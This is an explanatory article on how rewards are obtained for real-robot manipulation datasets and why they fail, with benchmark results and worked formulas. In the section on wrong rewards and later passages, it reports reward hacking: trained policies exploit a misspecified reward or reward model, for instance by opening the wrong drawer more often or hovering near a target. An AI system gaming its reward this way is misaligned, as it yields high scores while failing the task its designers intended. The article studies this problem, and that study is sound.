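# Reward labels in real-robot manipulation data, and why learned rewards fail on physical hardware

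## Rewards, recorded data and what a robot can measure

In reinforcement learning, a machine acts, receives a number called the reward that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher rewards. In a physics simulator, a few lines of code can calculate the reward because the program already stores the position of every object. A real robot arm has no such record, so the people training it have to get the reward from sensors, human judgement or a separate neural network that looks at the camera images. All of these sources are sometimes wrong, and the robot then learns behaviour its trainers didn't intend.

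One small example illustrates most of the ideas. A robot arm has to push a cube across a table onto a painted mark.

### States, actions and returns

The state is the full situation at one moment, including the cube's position, the angle of every joint and the speed of everything that is moving. An action is the next command to the motors, such as "move the fingertip one centimetre to the left". The reward function assigns a number to each step. An episode (also called a trajectory or rollout) is one attempt from start to finish. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot senses to its next action.

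*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes the state from an observation, which is whatever information about the state reaches the learner. A cube's true position is part of the state, but the robot gets only a picture of the cube or a tracking program's estimate of where it is.

The simplest reward for the cube task is 1 when the cube is on the mark and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is sparse, since nearly every step earns nothing. A dense reward also scores partial progress, for instance by giving a higher number the closer the cube gets. Either way, learning aims at the total over an episode and not at any single step. That total is the discounted return:

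$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma^t r_t$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $H$ is the last step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the episode ends with a reward of 1 when the cube reaches the mark, a push that gets it there at step 100 has a return of about 0.37, compared with about 0.13 at step 200. The faster push has a higher return even though both succeed. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return. This is an average over episodes, because friction and sensor noise make the same policy produce a different episode each time.

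A value function predicts the return from a given point onwards. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the robot starts in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the robot first takes action $a$. With these a learner can credit a push that earns nothing itself but leaves the cube in a good spot for the next one. Many algorithms estimate $Q$ from a relation between neighbouring steps:

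$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and the next action. The relation has an awkward side effect. A wrong reward at one step feeds into the estimated value of the steps that led up to it, so a single bad label can make a whole approach look good.

### One record of a dataset

A dataset for learning from past episodes is a long list of steps. One step of the cube task might look like this (the numbers are invented):

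| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Observation | Joint angles and speeds; estimated cube position, 10 cm from the mark |
| Action | Move the fingertip 1 cm towards the mark |
| Reward | −0.09, minus the distance in metres that remains after the push |
| Next observation | Joint angles and speeds; estimated cube position, 9 cm from the mark |

*Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023) describes the TriFinger datasets, which record a real three-fingered robot pushing and lifting a cube. The datasets also include fingertip forces, the delay of the camera images and a confidence value for the tracker's estimate.

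The robot measured its joint angles and carried out the recorded action, but a person chose the rule that produced the reward of −0.09 and could later choose a different one. Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, describe their records as state, action and next state, without a reward. When they reuse episodes of one task to train another, they apply the new task's reward function to the old steps. The same video of an arm pushing a cube can thus be labeled a success, a failure or a half-finished job, depending on the task and who labels it. Because the rewards are assigned separately, old recordings can be reused, but a dataset with flawless recordings can still have useless rewards.

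### Learning with the robot running, and learning from records

In online reinforcement learning, the robot tries its current policy, records what happened, improves the policy and tries again. It can also learn from old episodes kept in a buffer, but it keeps collecting new ones. Offline reinforcement learning, called batch reinforcement learning in older papers, trains the policy on a fixed set of recorded steps and runs it on hardware only after training ends. Behaviour cloning also uses recorded episodes but ignores rewards. It treats the recorded actions as correct and trains the policy to reproduce them.

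| Method | Recorded episodes | Rewards | Robot running during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reinforcement learning | Optional | Needed for each new step or episode | Yes |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Needed; quality may vary | Needed for the recorded data | No |
| Behaviour cloning | Needed; should be mostly good | None | No |

One reason to use rewards despite their problems is that cloning, which needs none, copies bad behaviour along with good. Suppose one recorded episode pushes the cube halfway and then stalls, and another starts from halfway and finishes. Cloning does not favour the finish over the stall, but training with rewards can, at least in principle, produce a policy that joins the two good halves. Recorded data often contains such suboptimal behaviour, and *From Suboptimal to Optimal* (2026) treats learning a good policy from it as the central difficulty of the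 offline setting.

Small errors also compound. Levine and colleagues give the standard result for a policy that copies the best possible actions and errs with probability $\epsilon$ on situations like those in the data. Over episodes of $H$ steps, the best general bound on its expected number of mistakes grows as $H^2\epsilon$, apart from a constant. One slip puts the cube somewhere that never appears in the recordings, where the policy may not act sensibly and can slip again. If the robot can instead visit its own mistakes and get correct answers for them, the bound falls to $H\epsilon$. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, that is 10 mistakes against 0.1. These are worst cases, and real policies often recover, but a robot that can't practise has a much weaker guarantee.

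Offline reinforcement learning also has this problem, called distribution shift, in which the policy meets situations that differ from its training data. If anything, it is more prone to the problem because it aims to do better than the recordings. To choose a better action, the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions nobody tried, and *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls the resulting mistakes extrapolation error. A common remedy is to keep the new policy close to the recorded actions, but no remedy helps if the recordings contain no trace of a good outcome.

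### Why not simply let the robot practise?

Robot hardware wears out. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021), a review of several real-robot projects, reports that wear on a gripper's fingers reduced the best grasping policy's performance by 5% in as little as 800 grasps on a single robot. Exploration can cause further damage, because algorithms usually explore by adding random noise to the actions. On a physical arm, this noise causes jerks that can damage motors and gearboxes, or makes the arm hit the table.

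Someone also has to put the cube back after each trial. A simulator resets the scene with one command, but the same review describes two projects in which people reset it by hand. In one they returned a hockey puck, and in the other they carried a walking robot back to its start. Both projects stopped at under 1,000 trials, partly because the work gave people back pain.

Recorded data spreads this burden over many later experiments, but much of it remains. Zhou and colleagues spent more than 800 robot hours and 270 hours of human labour on a study with some 6,500 episodes. Much of that effort went into testing, because nobody can tell how good an offline policy is without running it. Online practice can also work. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) trained a real arm to push mugs onto a coaster, drape cloth and shelve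 books with one to four hours of interaction for each task. Levine and colleagues concede that online learning may be quite feasible for a single manipulation skill. They argue for recorded data because a robot that must work in many kitchens with many objects would need far too much practice for each skill, unless it could draw on everything it had recorded before.

### What the robot can measure

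In a simulator, the cube's position is stored in memory, so the reward function can compute its exact distance from the mark at every step. A real arm has cameras, joint sensors and perhaps pressure sensors in its fingertips, but none of these measures that distance. The joint sensors give the hand's position accurately but provide no information about a cube the hand isn't touching. The pressure sensors detect contact, but not what was touched or where. The cameras capture the cube as a patch of coloured pixels, which software must find and convert into a position.

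Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2020) conclude in *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that a robot learning outside the laboratory has to get both the state and the reward from its own sensors. They also used simulation, where they could provide or withhold the exact reward, to measure how much its absence slows learning. On a task of moving an object to a set position, with exact object state as input and a reset after each episode, learning took roughly 200,000 samples with the true reward and about 700,000 with a reward learned from examples of success.

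Laboratories mostly get around this difficulty by adding equipment. Researchers have attached motion sensors to doors to measure how far they open, tracked liquids with thermal cameras and surrounded robots with motion-capture systems. Zhou and colleagues stuck AprilTags, printed square patterns that software can locate in an image, onto the object their arm had to move. For grasping, a simpler method is to check whether the gripper stopped before closing fully and to compare pictures of the bin before and after the attempt. This works well for detecting whether the robot picked something up, but is little help in telling whether it picked up the right thing. Every new task needs its own setup, which is why *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) still describes rewards for real robots as a choice between people labelling episodes by hand and brittle hand-written rules.

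### Three places where a reward goes wrong

A wrong reward in the dataset can come from the sensor, the rule or a trained model. It is useful to distinguish these sources because fixing one usually doesn't fix the others.

Sensor errors can make a reward wrong even when its rule is correct. On the TriFinger robots, camera-based tracking delivers the cube's position 100 to 200 milliseconds late, and accumulating dust disturbs the tracker. A cube sliding at 10 cm per second moves 1 to 2 cm in that time. The tolerance for a successful push is 2 cm, so an outdated position can change the reward.

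The rule or label can fail to express the task. If the reward counts a push as successful when the cube is on the mark at any moment, a hard shove that sends the cube across the mark and off the table counts as a success. Gürtler and colleagues therefore count success only at the end of the episode. In one of their sets of real pushes, the cube reached the goal at some moment in 72% of episodes but was there at the end in 51%. Better cameras would not fix this, because the same rule would reward the same shove even in a perfect simulator.

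Finally, a trained model can predict the label wrongly. A reward model is a neural network that takes camera images, often together with the written instruction, and outputs a reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that was told to open the middle drawer of a cabinet but opened the upper one. A reward model called Robometer scored the attempt as highly as one that opened the middle one. The camera images were fine and the instruction was clear, so any person labelling the video would have marked it a failure.

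The three can combine. If a tracker mislabels a thousand episodes and someone trains a reward model on those labels, the model can reproduce the tracker's errors and add its own. Nobody can distinguish the tracker's errors from the model's using only the final number.

### A wrong reward and a policy that profits from it

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey mainly about language models, defines a reward function as misspecified when the reward used in training ranks outcomes differently from how the designers would. Under the any-moment rule, the cube that flies across the mark and off the table scores 1 and a cube that stops three centimetres short scores 0, though most people would prefer the near miss. Some errors are harmless because they don't change the ranking. For example, if the reward is minus the distance and the tracker overstates every distance by one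 centimetre, episodes of equal length keep their order, so the error doesn't mislead the learner.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes exploitation, or reward hacking, as a policy gaining high reward through the reward function's misspecification. A dataset's reward function can be misspecified even if nobody trains on it. Exploitation begins when training makes the behaviour that benefits from the error more common. Luo and colleagues observed both stages with the drawers. On a physical arm, their starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, and policies trained in simulation against Robometer's scores did so in 24.2%.

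A stricter, formal definition reserves "reward hacking" for cases where performance on the true objective falls as training continues. The drawer policies would not clearly qualify, since they also opened the correct drawer more often than before. The wider sense seems more useful for robots, because opening the wrong drawer three times as often is a problem even if the success rate went up.

A stronger learner may make the effects of a bad reward worse. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four environments with deliberately faulty rewards and found that more capable agents often scored higher on the faulty reward and lower on the true one. A policy also has more opportunity to exploit reward errors if it can act while it learns. Singh and colleagues point out that a policy in training can reach states that the success classifier wasn't trained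 on and collect false successes there. An offline learner is limited to the errors already in the recordings and its own wrong inferences about actions that nobody recorded.

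## Pushing, lifting and grasping data with rewards computed from sensors

Rewards computed from sensors work best with one known object in a space designed for it. The TriFinger robots nearly meet these conditions. Each has three arms set 120 degrees apart around a bowl-shaped arena, three cameras, steady LED lighting and one coloured cube. Ten times a second, a tracking program estimates the cube's position and orientation from the camera images. A formula then converts the latest estimate into a reward.

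### Recording the TriFinger data

Gürtler and colleagues trained their expert policies in a physics simulator and used the real robots only to record and test. In the Push task, the fingers must move the cube to a random spot on the arena floor. In the Lift task, they must flip the cube until it is roughly the right way up, grasp it, raise it and match a target position and orientation in the air. Training took 0.83 billion simulated steps for Push and 1.72 billion for Lift.

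Policies trained in simulation often fail on hardware, so the researchers varied the simulated physics between episodes. They changed the friction, added noise to observations and actions, and applied random forces to the cube. They also simulated the tracker's slow refresh rate and its delay. Even so, performance on the real robots depended heavily on the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. They tested policies from 20 seeds on the hardware and kept the best one.

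Six robots then recorded the data without supervision. Each robot repeatedly picked a new target, ran the policy for 15 seconds (Push) or 30 seconds (Lift), and swept the cube away from the wall with a pre-recorded movement. After every eight pushes or six lifts, it checked its cameras, joints and tracking. If a check failed, the software switched that robot off and emailed the maintainers. This automation removed most of the tiring resetting that earlier projects required, although someone still had to clean off the dust before each dataset.

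A full Push dataset contains 16 hours of recording, or 3,840 episodes and 2.8 million steps. A full Lift dataset contains 20 hours, 2,400 episodes and 3.6 million steps. Each task has four main variants:

| Variant | Source of the episodes |
|---|---|
| Expert | The fully trained policy |
| Mixed | Policies saved at many stages of training: 22 for Push, 59 for Lift |
| Weak&Expert | Half from the expert, half from an early policy with noise added to its motor commands |
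| Half-Expert | Only the expert half of Weak&Expert, so half the size |

If a learner does worse on Weak&Expert than on Expert, training it on Half-Expert separates the effect of having fewer good episodes from the effect of having bad ones mixed in. The researchers also ran the same policies in simulation, so every real dataset has a simulated counterpart.

### The distance reward

For Push, the reward depends only on the distance $\|x\|$ between the cube and its target:

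$$k(x) = \frac{b+2}{\exp(a\|x\|) + b + \exp(-a\|x\|)}$$

The constant $a$ sets how quickly the reward falls with distance, and $b$ sets how sensitive it is to small distances. The datasets use $a = 30$ and $b = 2$, with distances in metres. At 2 cm, $a\|x\|$ is 0.6, so the reward is $4 / (1.822 + 2 + 0.549)$, or about 0.92. The same calculation gives:

| Distance from target | Reward per step |
|---|---|
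| 0 cm | 1.00 |
| 2 cm | 0.92 |
| 5 cm | 0.60 |
| 10 cm | 0.18 |

The robot receives 50 commands a second, so a 15-second push has 750 steps and a maximum undiscounted return of 750. The expert's pushes on the real robot had an average return of 660. The tracker updates its estimate of the cube's position only ten times a second, so about five consecutive steps share the same estimate.

The reward for Lift also depends on the cube's orientation. It is the average of the formula's values for the cube's eight corners, so position and rotation don't need separate weights. The cube is 6.5 cm wide. If its centre is on target but it is rotated a quarter turn too far about the vertical axis, every corner is 6.5 cm from where it should be and the reward is 0.44.

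Success at the end of the episode is a separate yes-or-no measure. Besides meeting the 2 cm tolerance, a lifted object must be within 22 degrees of the target orientation. A few millimetres of tracking error can change the success label while barely affecting the reward. Suppose a cube rests 1.8 cm from its target, which gives a reward of 0.93. If the tracker places it 4 mm too far out, the reward falls only to 0.90, but the success is recorded as a failure. An error in the other direction could record a near miss as a success. Random errors in the dense reward also tend to average out over hundreds of steps, while the success label depends only on the last moment.

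Because the reward slopes gently near the target, a policy can collect most of the available reward while failing every episode. A policy that leaves the cube 2.5 cm away gets 0.87 at every step but never succeeds.

### What offline learning achieved

Gürtler and colleagues compared behaviour cloning with several offline reinforcement learning algorithms. Critic Regularized Regression (CRR) copies recorded actions too, but gives more weight to those with a high estimated value. Advantage Weighted Actor Critic (AWAC) improves the policy while holding it close to the recorded behaviour. Implicit Q-Learning (IQL) avoids estimating the value of actions that nobody recorded. The researchers trained each algorithm with five seeds and tested every resulting policy on 48 real pushes or 36 real lifts. These are the success rates with the algorithms' default settings:

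| Dataset | Recorded episodes | Cloning | CRR | AWAC | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push, simulated Expert | 95% | 83% | 94% | 92% | 88% |
| Push, real Expert | 92% | 74% | 87% | 80% | 75% |
| Push, real Half-Expert | 92% | 66% | 78% | 76% | 70% |
| Push, real Weak&Expert | 51% | 48% | 84% | 69% | 68% |
| Push, simulated Mixed | 76% | 53% | 9% | 84% | 69% |
| Push, real Mixed | 49% | 29% | 30% | 61% | 66% |
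| Lift, simulated Expert | 87% | 64% | 80% | 75% | 47% |
| Lift, real Expert | 66% | 27% | 57% | 24% | 29% |
| Lift, real Half-Expert | 68% | 15% | 38% | 12% | 12% |
| Lift, real Weak&Expert | 40% | 2% | 17% | 3% | 11% |

The best evidence that rewards help comes from the real Weak&Expert set for Push. Cloning copied good and bad episodes alike, and its success rate was about the same as that of the recorded episodes. CRR trained on the same data succeeded 84% of the time, at least as good as the 78% it reached when trained on the expert half alone. The rewards evidently helped it favour the better actions.

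That doesn't hold for every dataset. On the real Mixed pushing data, CRR did no better than cloning, while IQL beat the recordings by 17 percentage points. CRR did even worse on the simulated Mixed set, so the hardware can't explain its poor result. All these algorithms had access to rewards computed by the same formula, but how much the rewards helped depended on the algorithm and the mix of episodes.

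The results for Lift are less encouraging. CRR succeeded in 38% of lifts after training on the expert half of the data, but in only 17% once the weak episodes were added. The weak episodes hurt performance even though their rewards came from the same formula as the good ones. Gürtler and colleagues conclude that the algorithms still behave much like cloning and do worse when the data includes suboptimal behavior. The recordings probably contain more useful material than the algorithms extracted. In the real Expert set for Lift, the cube matched its target pose at some point in 87% of episodes, but the robot often dropped it before the end.

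The drawback of the gentle slope also appeared on hardware. On the real Weak&Expert lifts, IQL had an average return of 827 and CRR only 633, but IQL's success rate was 11% and CRR's was 17%. IQL often brought the cube close to the target pose without getting within the tolerance. The success rates are too uncertain to make much of the difference between them, but IQL's far higher return clearly didn't bring more successes.

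### Why the real robots are harder

Learned policies fell further behind the expert on real robots than in simulation, and noise and delay alone can't account for the gap. The real tracker's estimates jitter, so Gürtler and colleagues tested the effect of noise by recording simulated Lift datasets with increasing noise in the observations and actions, up to twice the level they had measured on the real robots. The simulator already included the delays. Both the expert and the learned policies got worse only slowly as the noise increased.

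Differences between individual robots don't seem to explain it either. On a robot that had recorded none of the data, CRR succeeded in 91% of pushes and 64% of lifts, slightly above its averages on the other robots.

That leaves the physics of contact as the likely cause. The fingertips are soft and the arms flex, but the simulator treats everything as rigid. The researchers reached this explanation by elimination and did not test it directly. Their experiment also doesn't separate noise in the reward labels from noise in the policy's observations. Still, it suggests that much of the gap would remain even with a perfect tracker.

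### A competition on the same data

*Real Robot Challenge 2022* (Gürtler, Widmaier and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which teams trained policies on four of the real datasets and submitted them over the internet to run on the robots. The datasets were Expert and Weak&Expert (called "Mixed" in the contest) for each task. Teams could see their scores and videos of their runs but could not collect more training data. They submitted 1,660 jobs, each lasting about four minutes. The organisers ranked the teams mainly by average return.

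The winners, from University College Dublin, filtered the data and used behaviour cloning on the episodes they kept. They knew that half of each Weak&Expert dataset came from an expert, but the expert and weak episodes performed too similarly to be separated by simple manual rules. So they trained a neural network on a small set of the highest-scoring episodes to recognise that style of behaviour. They added the similar episodes it found to the training set and retrained it, repeating this until it found no new ones.

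With this filtering, cloning's success rate on Weak&Expert rose from 48% to 83% for Push and from 9% to 46% for Lift. The winners also rotated the recorded data to exploit the robot's symmetry, so filtering doesn't fully explain their results. Theirs was the only entry with a higher overall score than the policies that had recorded the data. The reward mattered only for finding the first few good episodes, and the winners didn't have to estimate the value of every action.

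One of the teams in joint third place worked on the sensor data instead. Their program accepted a new cube position only if its delay and the tracker's confidence passed a check, and otherwise kept the old one. It smoothed the accepted positions with a moving average. The team also used a form of cloning, and slightly outscored a team using IQL. The organisers think the handling of tracking errors may be the reason.

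The contest also gives a clearer example of similar returns with different success rates. On the Weak&Expert lifts, the second-placed team had an average return of 717, about the same as the 707 that CRR had reached in the earlier benchmark, but the team succeeded in 13% of the lifts and CRR in 29%.

### Tagged lids and weighed ingredients

Few laboratories own a TriFinger robot. Two other datasets use a Franka Panda, a common tabletop arm, and get their rewards in simpler ways.

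The first is Real-ORL, the study by Zhou and colleagues that used AprilTags. Its training data contains about 3,000 episodes: 1,000 of reaching to a point, 731 of sliding a heavy glass lid along the table, 609 of lifting it and 616 of placing it on a chopping board. The researchers used hand-written programs to move the arm in all of them, arguing that nobody would want to run noisy or half-trained policies on a real robot just to obtain bad examples. Most episodes are therefore fairly good, unlike those in the TriFinger Mixed sets.

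The rewards are simple sums of distances. For sliding, the reward is

$$r = 1 - \left(2\,d_{\text{goal, tag}} + d_{\text{tag, gripper}}\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance in metres. If the lid's tag is 10 cm from the goal and 5 cm from the gripper, the reward is 0.75. The pick-and-place reward uses similar distances and adds a bonus for the lid's height. Zhou and colleagues then score an episode by the highest reward it reached at any moment. By that measure, an arm that lifts the lid and drops it can score as well as one that holds on.

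When trained on each task's own data, the best offline algorithms and cloning scored similarly. IQL scored 0.77 on sliding, against 0.68 for cloning, and 0.88 on lifting, against 0.82. Cloning did better on pick-and-place, with 0.82 against 0.75, and reaching was roughly a tie. These averages come from 12 to 36 test episodes per method, so the smaller differences are not very reliable. Offline learning had a clearer advantage where recordings were missing. After the researchers removed all slides that began in the middle of the table, AWAC scored 0.83 on slides starting there, and cloning scored 0.76.

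IQL scored 0.60 on pick-and-place after training on pick-and-place episodes, but 0.84 after training on slides and lifts with recalculated rewards. Zhou and colleagues saw that policies trained on slides grasped the lid more reliably and also earned the bonus for bringing it near the goal. Under this reward formula, dragging the lid to the right place can earn close to 1 out of a maximum of 1.15, so a score of 0.84 doesn't establish that the policy ever lifted the lid off the table.

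The second dataset bases its rewards on weight rather than distance. *Train Offline, Test Online* (Zhou, Dean and colleagues, 2023) presents TOTO, a benchmark in which a robot arm scoops material from a bowl or pours it into a cup. The reward is the number of grams that end up in the spoon or the cup. The dataset has 1,895 scooping and 1,003 pouring episodes. People wearing virtual-reality headsets controlled the arm in nearly all the pours and 41% of the scoops. The remaining episodes came mostly from replays of human movements and from simple behavior-cloned policies, both with added noise.

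Weight directly measures the task's goal, for nuts as well as for sweets. It is slow to obtain because a person has to weigh the transferred material and put it back whenever someone submits a policy for testing. Zhou, Dean and their coauthors suggest placing a scale under the cup, though a person would still have to deal with spills.

Cloning did best in these tests, succeeding in 83% of scoops and 72% of pours. IQL succeeded in 47% and 39%, and Decision Transformer, an offline method that predicts actions from recent history and a desired return, in 28% and 0%. The comparison was uneven. The spoon is above the bowl both before and after a scoop, so a policy that sees only the present moment can easily confuse the two. Cloning avoided this problem by committing to 50 actions at a time, while IQL received no history. The researchers also trained fewer copies of the offline methods than of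 cloning.

Like the winning entry in the TriFinger contest, the cloned policy did benefit from the rewards, because it was trained only on episodes with a reward above zero. In a separate test on scooping, a policy trained on the successful episodes moved 8.1 grams on average, and one trained on all episodes moved 5.0 grams. How well a policy appears to perform also depends on the measure. TOTO counts any positive weight as a success, even if the spoon is nearly empty. A method that imitates the most similar recorded situation scooped slightly more than cloning on average (7.9 grams against 7.4) but succeeded in only 64% of attempts.

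### Grasping at scale

Grasping needs less equipment than any of these tasks. In *QT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on more than 580,000 real grasp attempts. They call the method self-supervised, meaning the robots generated their own training labels. At ten seconds per attempt, a person would need about 1,600 hours to label them by eye.

The usual automatic check for a successful grasp combines how far the gripper closed with pictures of the bin before and after the attempt. Either signal can be wrong on its own, because fingers can jam and objects can roll, but together they are fairly reliable.

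Grasping suits rewards computed from sensors because the result is close to a plain yes or no and is known within seconds. The check doesn't require the object's name, shape or exact position, so the same rule works for a sponge and a stapler. The robot can also drop the object back into the bin and start again without anyone resetting the scene.

Google Research's *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* describes seven robots collecting grasps of more than 1,000 different objects. In 700 test attempts on objects it had not seen before, the trained policy succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 78% for an earlier method. According to *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned*, the policy reached 86% from old recordings alone, and 28,000 further grasps with the robot running, a small addition to the dataset, raised that to 96%.

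Testing on real robots is still not routine. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark of algorithms meant to withstand disturbances, mostly uses standard simulator tasks, and its drawer-opening test with a Franka arm is also simulated. On real robots, some newer methods combine recorded data with further practice and human corrections. *WorldSample* (2026) still identifies the cost of physical trials as the main obstacle. The TriFinger, Real-ORL and TOTO results are therefore still useful evidence on purely offline learning, although they cover only a few tasks.

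### Cloth, unfamiliar objects and unmarked scenes

All these rewards depend on reducing the outcome to a quantity that a sensor can measure. For a rigid cube, a position and an orientation are enough, since they determine where all eight corners are. A towel's shape can't be described with so few numbers. An AprilTag on one corner would locate that corner, but the rest of the towel could be folded, twisted or hanging off the table. Even tags on every corner wouldn't show a crease in the middle.

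Rewards computed from sensors are also difficult to extend to unfamiliar objects. The TriFinger tracker works with one coloured cube inside a well-lit housing, and Real-ORL needs a tag on any object the arm has to move. A household robot would encounter hundreds of untagged objects, some of them transparent, soft or half hidden behind others. The grasp check works with such varied objects, but only because it doesn't identify which one the gripper is holding.

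Old recordings are the hardest case because nobody can add a sensor afterwards. If a laboratory filmed an arm pouring nuts but didn't weigh them, nobody can recover their weight. But a person watching the video can usually judge whether the cup was filling up.

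## Human progress curves used to label hundreds of hours of robot data

In *A Framework for Data-Driven Robotics*, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind (2019) turned people's judgements of a robot's progress into rewards. They used a single Sawyer robot arm over a basket 35 cm square. In their method, reward sketching, a person draws a curve of the robot's progress underneath a video. A neural network learns from several hundred of these curves and then assigns rewards to every stored episode, including those recorded for other tasks. The peer-reviewed version appeared in 2020 as *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*.

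### From a demonstration to a trained policy

Suppose the new task is to lift a green block from a basket that also holds a red and a blue one. A person first steers the arm with a six-axis mouse or virtual-reality controllers and records some successful lifts, and perhaps a few failures. These demonstrations go into an archive called NeverEnding Storage, which keeps the camera and sensor data from everything the robot does. That includes demonstrations of other tasks, runs of good and bad policies, and runs of a script that moves the gripper to random places and opens and closes it at random times.

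An annotator then sketches progress curves for a small part of the archive. Moving the cursor along a video's timeline displays the matching frame, and the cursor's height sets that frame's value between 0 and 1. A green band at the top of the scale is reserved for frames in which the goal has been achieved. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The demonstrations provide most of the good examples, and episodes from other tasks provide bad ones, since a robot handling the red block usually leaves the green one on the floor.

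The reward model learns from the curves and then scores every stored frame, so an old stacking episode gets a second set of rewards, for lifting, without anyone looking at it again. Real-ORL also reused old recordings, by recalculating distances, but the reward model needs no tag on the object.

The policy then learns offline from the relabelled archive. A quarter of each training batch comes from the target task and the rest from the whole archive. The algorithm is a variant of D4PG, which estimates the value of actions and shifts the policy towards those with higher estimates. Unlike the offline methods in the TriFinger comparison, it has no term that keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

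Finally, the researchers run the promising policies on the arm and add those episodes to the archive. If a policy keeps failing in some situation, a person can take over the controls, demonstrate what to do and sketch a progress curve for the demonstration. Each policy trains without running on the robot, but the project as a whole alternates between training policies and recording new episodes.

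### Turning a curve into a reward

Cabi and colleagues trained the network on the order of frames within an episode, plus a yes-or-no judgement of success, rather than on the drawn values. They did this because they found that annotators largely agreed on which moments of an episode were better than others, but often used different overall scales. One person might draw a firm grasp at 0.4 and another at 0.7, so a network trained to reproduce those values would get two different targets for nearly the same picture.

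Let $s(x)$ be the value that the annotator drew for frame $x$, and $r(x)$ the reward that the network predicts. For two frames $x_t$ and $x_q$ from the same episode, the ranking loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = \max\{0,\; r(x_t) - r(x_q) + 0.1\} \quad \text{if } s(x_q) - s(x_t) > 0.2$$

and zero otherwise. If the annotator drew $x_q$ more than 0.2 higher than $x_t$, the network must also score it at least 0.1 higher. This is a hinge loss, which is zero once the condition holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. A second hinge loss deals with success:

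$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} \max\{0,\; 0.9 - r(x)\} & \text{if } s(x) > 0.85 \\ \max\{0,\; r(x) - 0.7\} & \text{if } s(x) < 0.85 \end{cases}$$

A successful frame should score at least 0.9, and an unsuccessful one at most 0.7. The total loss is the ranking loss plus ten times the success loss.

Suppose the annotator draws 0.3 for a frame where the gripper hovers over the green block, and 0.9 for a later frame where the block is in the air. Before training, the network outputs 0.55 and 0.60 for these frames.

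| | Hovering frame | Lifted frame |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn value | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Predicted reward | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Success loss | 0, since 0.55 is below 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.60 = 0.30 |

The drawn values differ by 0.6, so the ranking loss applies. It equals 0.55 − 0.60 + 0.1, or 0.05, because the predictions are in the right order but too close together. The total is 0.05 + 10 × 0.30 = 3.05, nearly all of it from the success term. Both losses would fall to zero if training moved the predictions to 0.40 and 0.92, or to 0.10 and 0.95. If the two drawn values had been 0.30 and 0.45, the ranking loss would not have applied, because a difference that small may come only from an unsteady hand.

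This tolerance lets the network largely determine how much reward partial progress earns, although the annotators determine the order of the frames and where success begins. An unsuccessful frame can score 0.7 without any penalty. Over a 200-step episode, a robot that hovers at 0.7 throughout would collect 140 in undiscounted reward, while one that spends 100 steps at 0.3 and then holds the block at 0.9 would collect only 120. The hovering robot would still earn more by finishing the lift, so the flaw matters mainly when the last step is difficult or risks undoing the robot's progress. The TriFinger policies that brought the cube close to its target pose without reaching it had a similar incentive.

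### How few episodes people sketched

Cabi and colleagues built two datasets, one with the coloured blocks and one with a soft ball, a rope and a piece of cloth. Episodes last up to 20 seconds, with ten commands a second.

| | Rigid blocks | Deformable objects |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 41,000 | 41,200 |
| Recording time | 208 hours | 215 hours |
| Episodes from the random script | 13,700 | 6,000 |
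| Episodes with a person at the controls | 6,500 | 3,000 |
| Sketched episodes | 894 for lifting, 1,201 for stacking | 585 for pulling up the cloth |

People drew progress curves for about 2% of the block episodes for lifting, 3% for stacking, and 1.4% of the deformable-object episodes for the cloth task. In most of the episodes with a human operator, the operator controlled the robot for only part of the time. Only about 600 of these episodes are full demonstrations of lifting or stacking.

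At an assumed 300 frames a minute, the 1,201 stacking sketches would take about 13 hours, compared with 208 hours of recording. But each new task needs its own full set of sketches, because a curve for lifting the green block doesn't measure progress with the cloth.

### Results on the robot

The researchers tested lifting and stacking under three conditions. The normal condition used familiar rectangular green blocks with a large red object near the centre. The hard condition used rarer shapes and smaller red objects in varied places. The unseen condition used green objects that were not in the training data. Each condition had ten starting positions, and a human operator judged whether each attempt succeeded. The table also includes ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed.

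| Policy | Lift: normal / hard / unseen | Stack: normal / hard / unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% / 80% / 50% | 60% / 40% / 40% |
| Without the random script's data | 80% / 70% / 20% | 50% / 30% / 30% |
| Only data from the target task | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0% / 10% / 0% |
| Value function predicts only an average return | 30% / 20% / 10% | 20% / 0% / 0% |

The cloth started in a different position at every trial, and the policy succeeded in 74% of 50 attempts. This is probably the most important result for the method, since no tag or position tracker would have provided the reward for this task.

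Eight successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 45% to 97%. The difference between 80% and 70% on hard lifts is a single trial and means very little, and even the drop from 50% to 20% on unseen objects could be luck. The 50 cloth trials give a narrower range for the true rate, roughly 60% to 85%.

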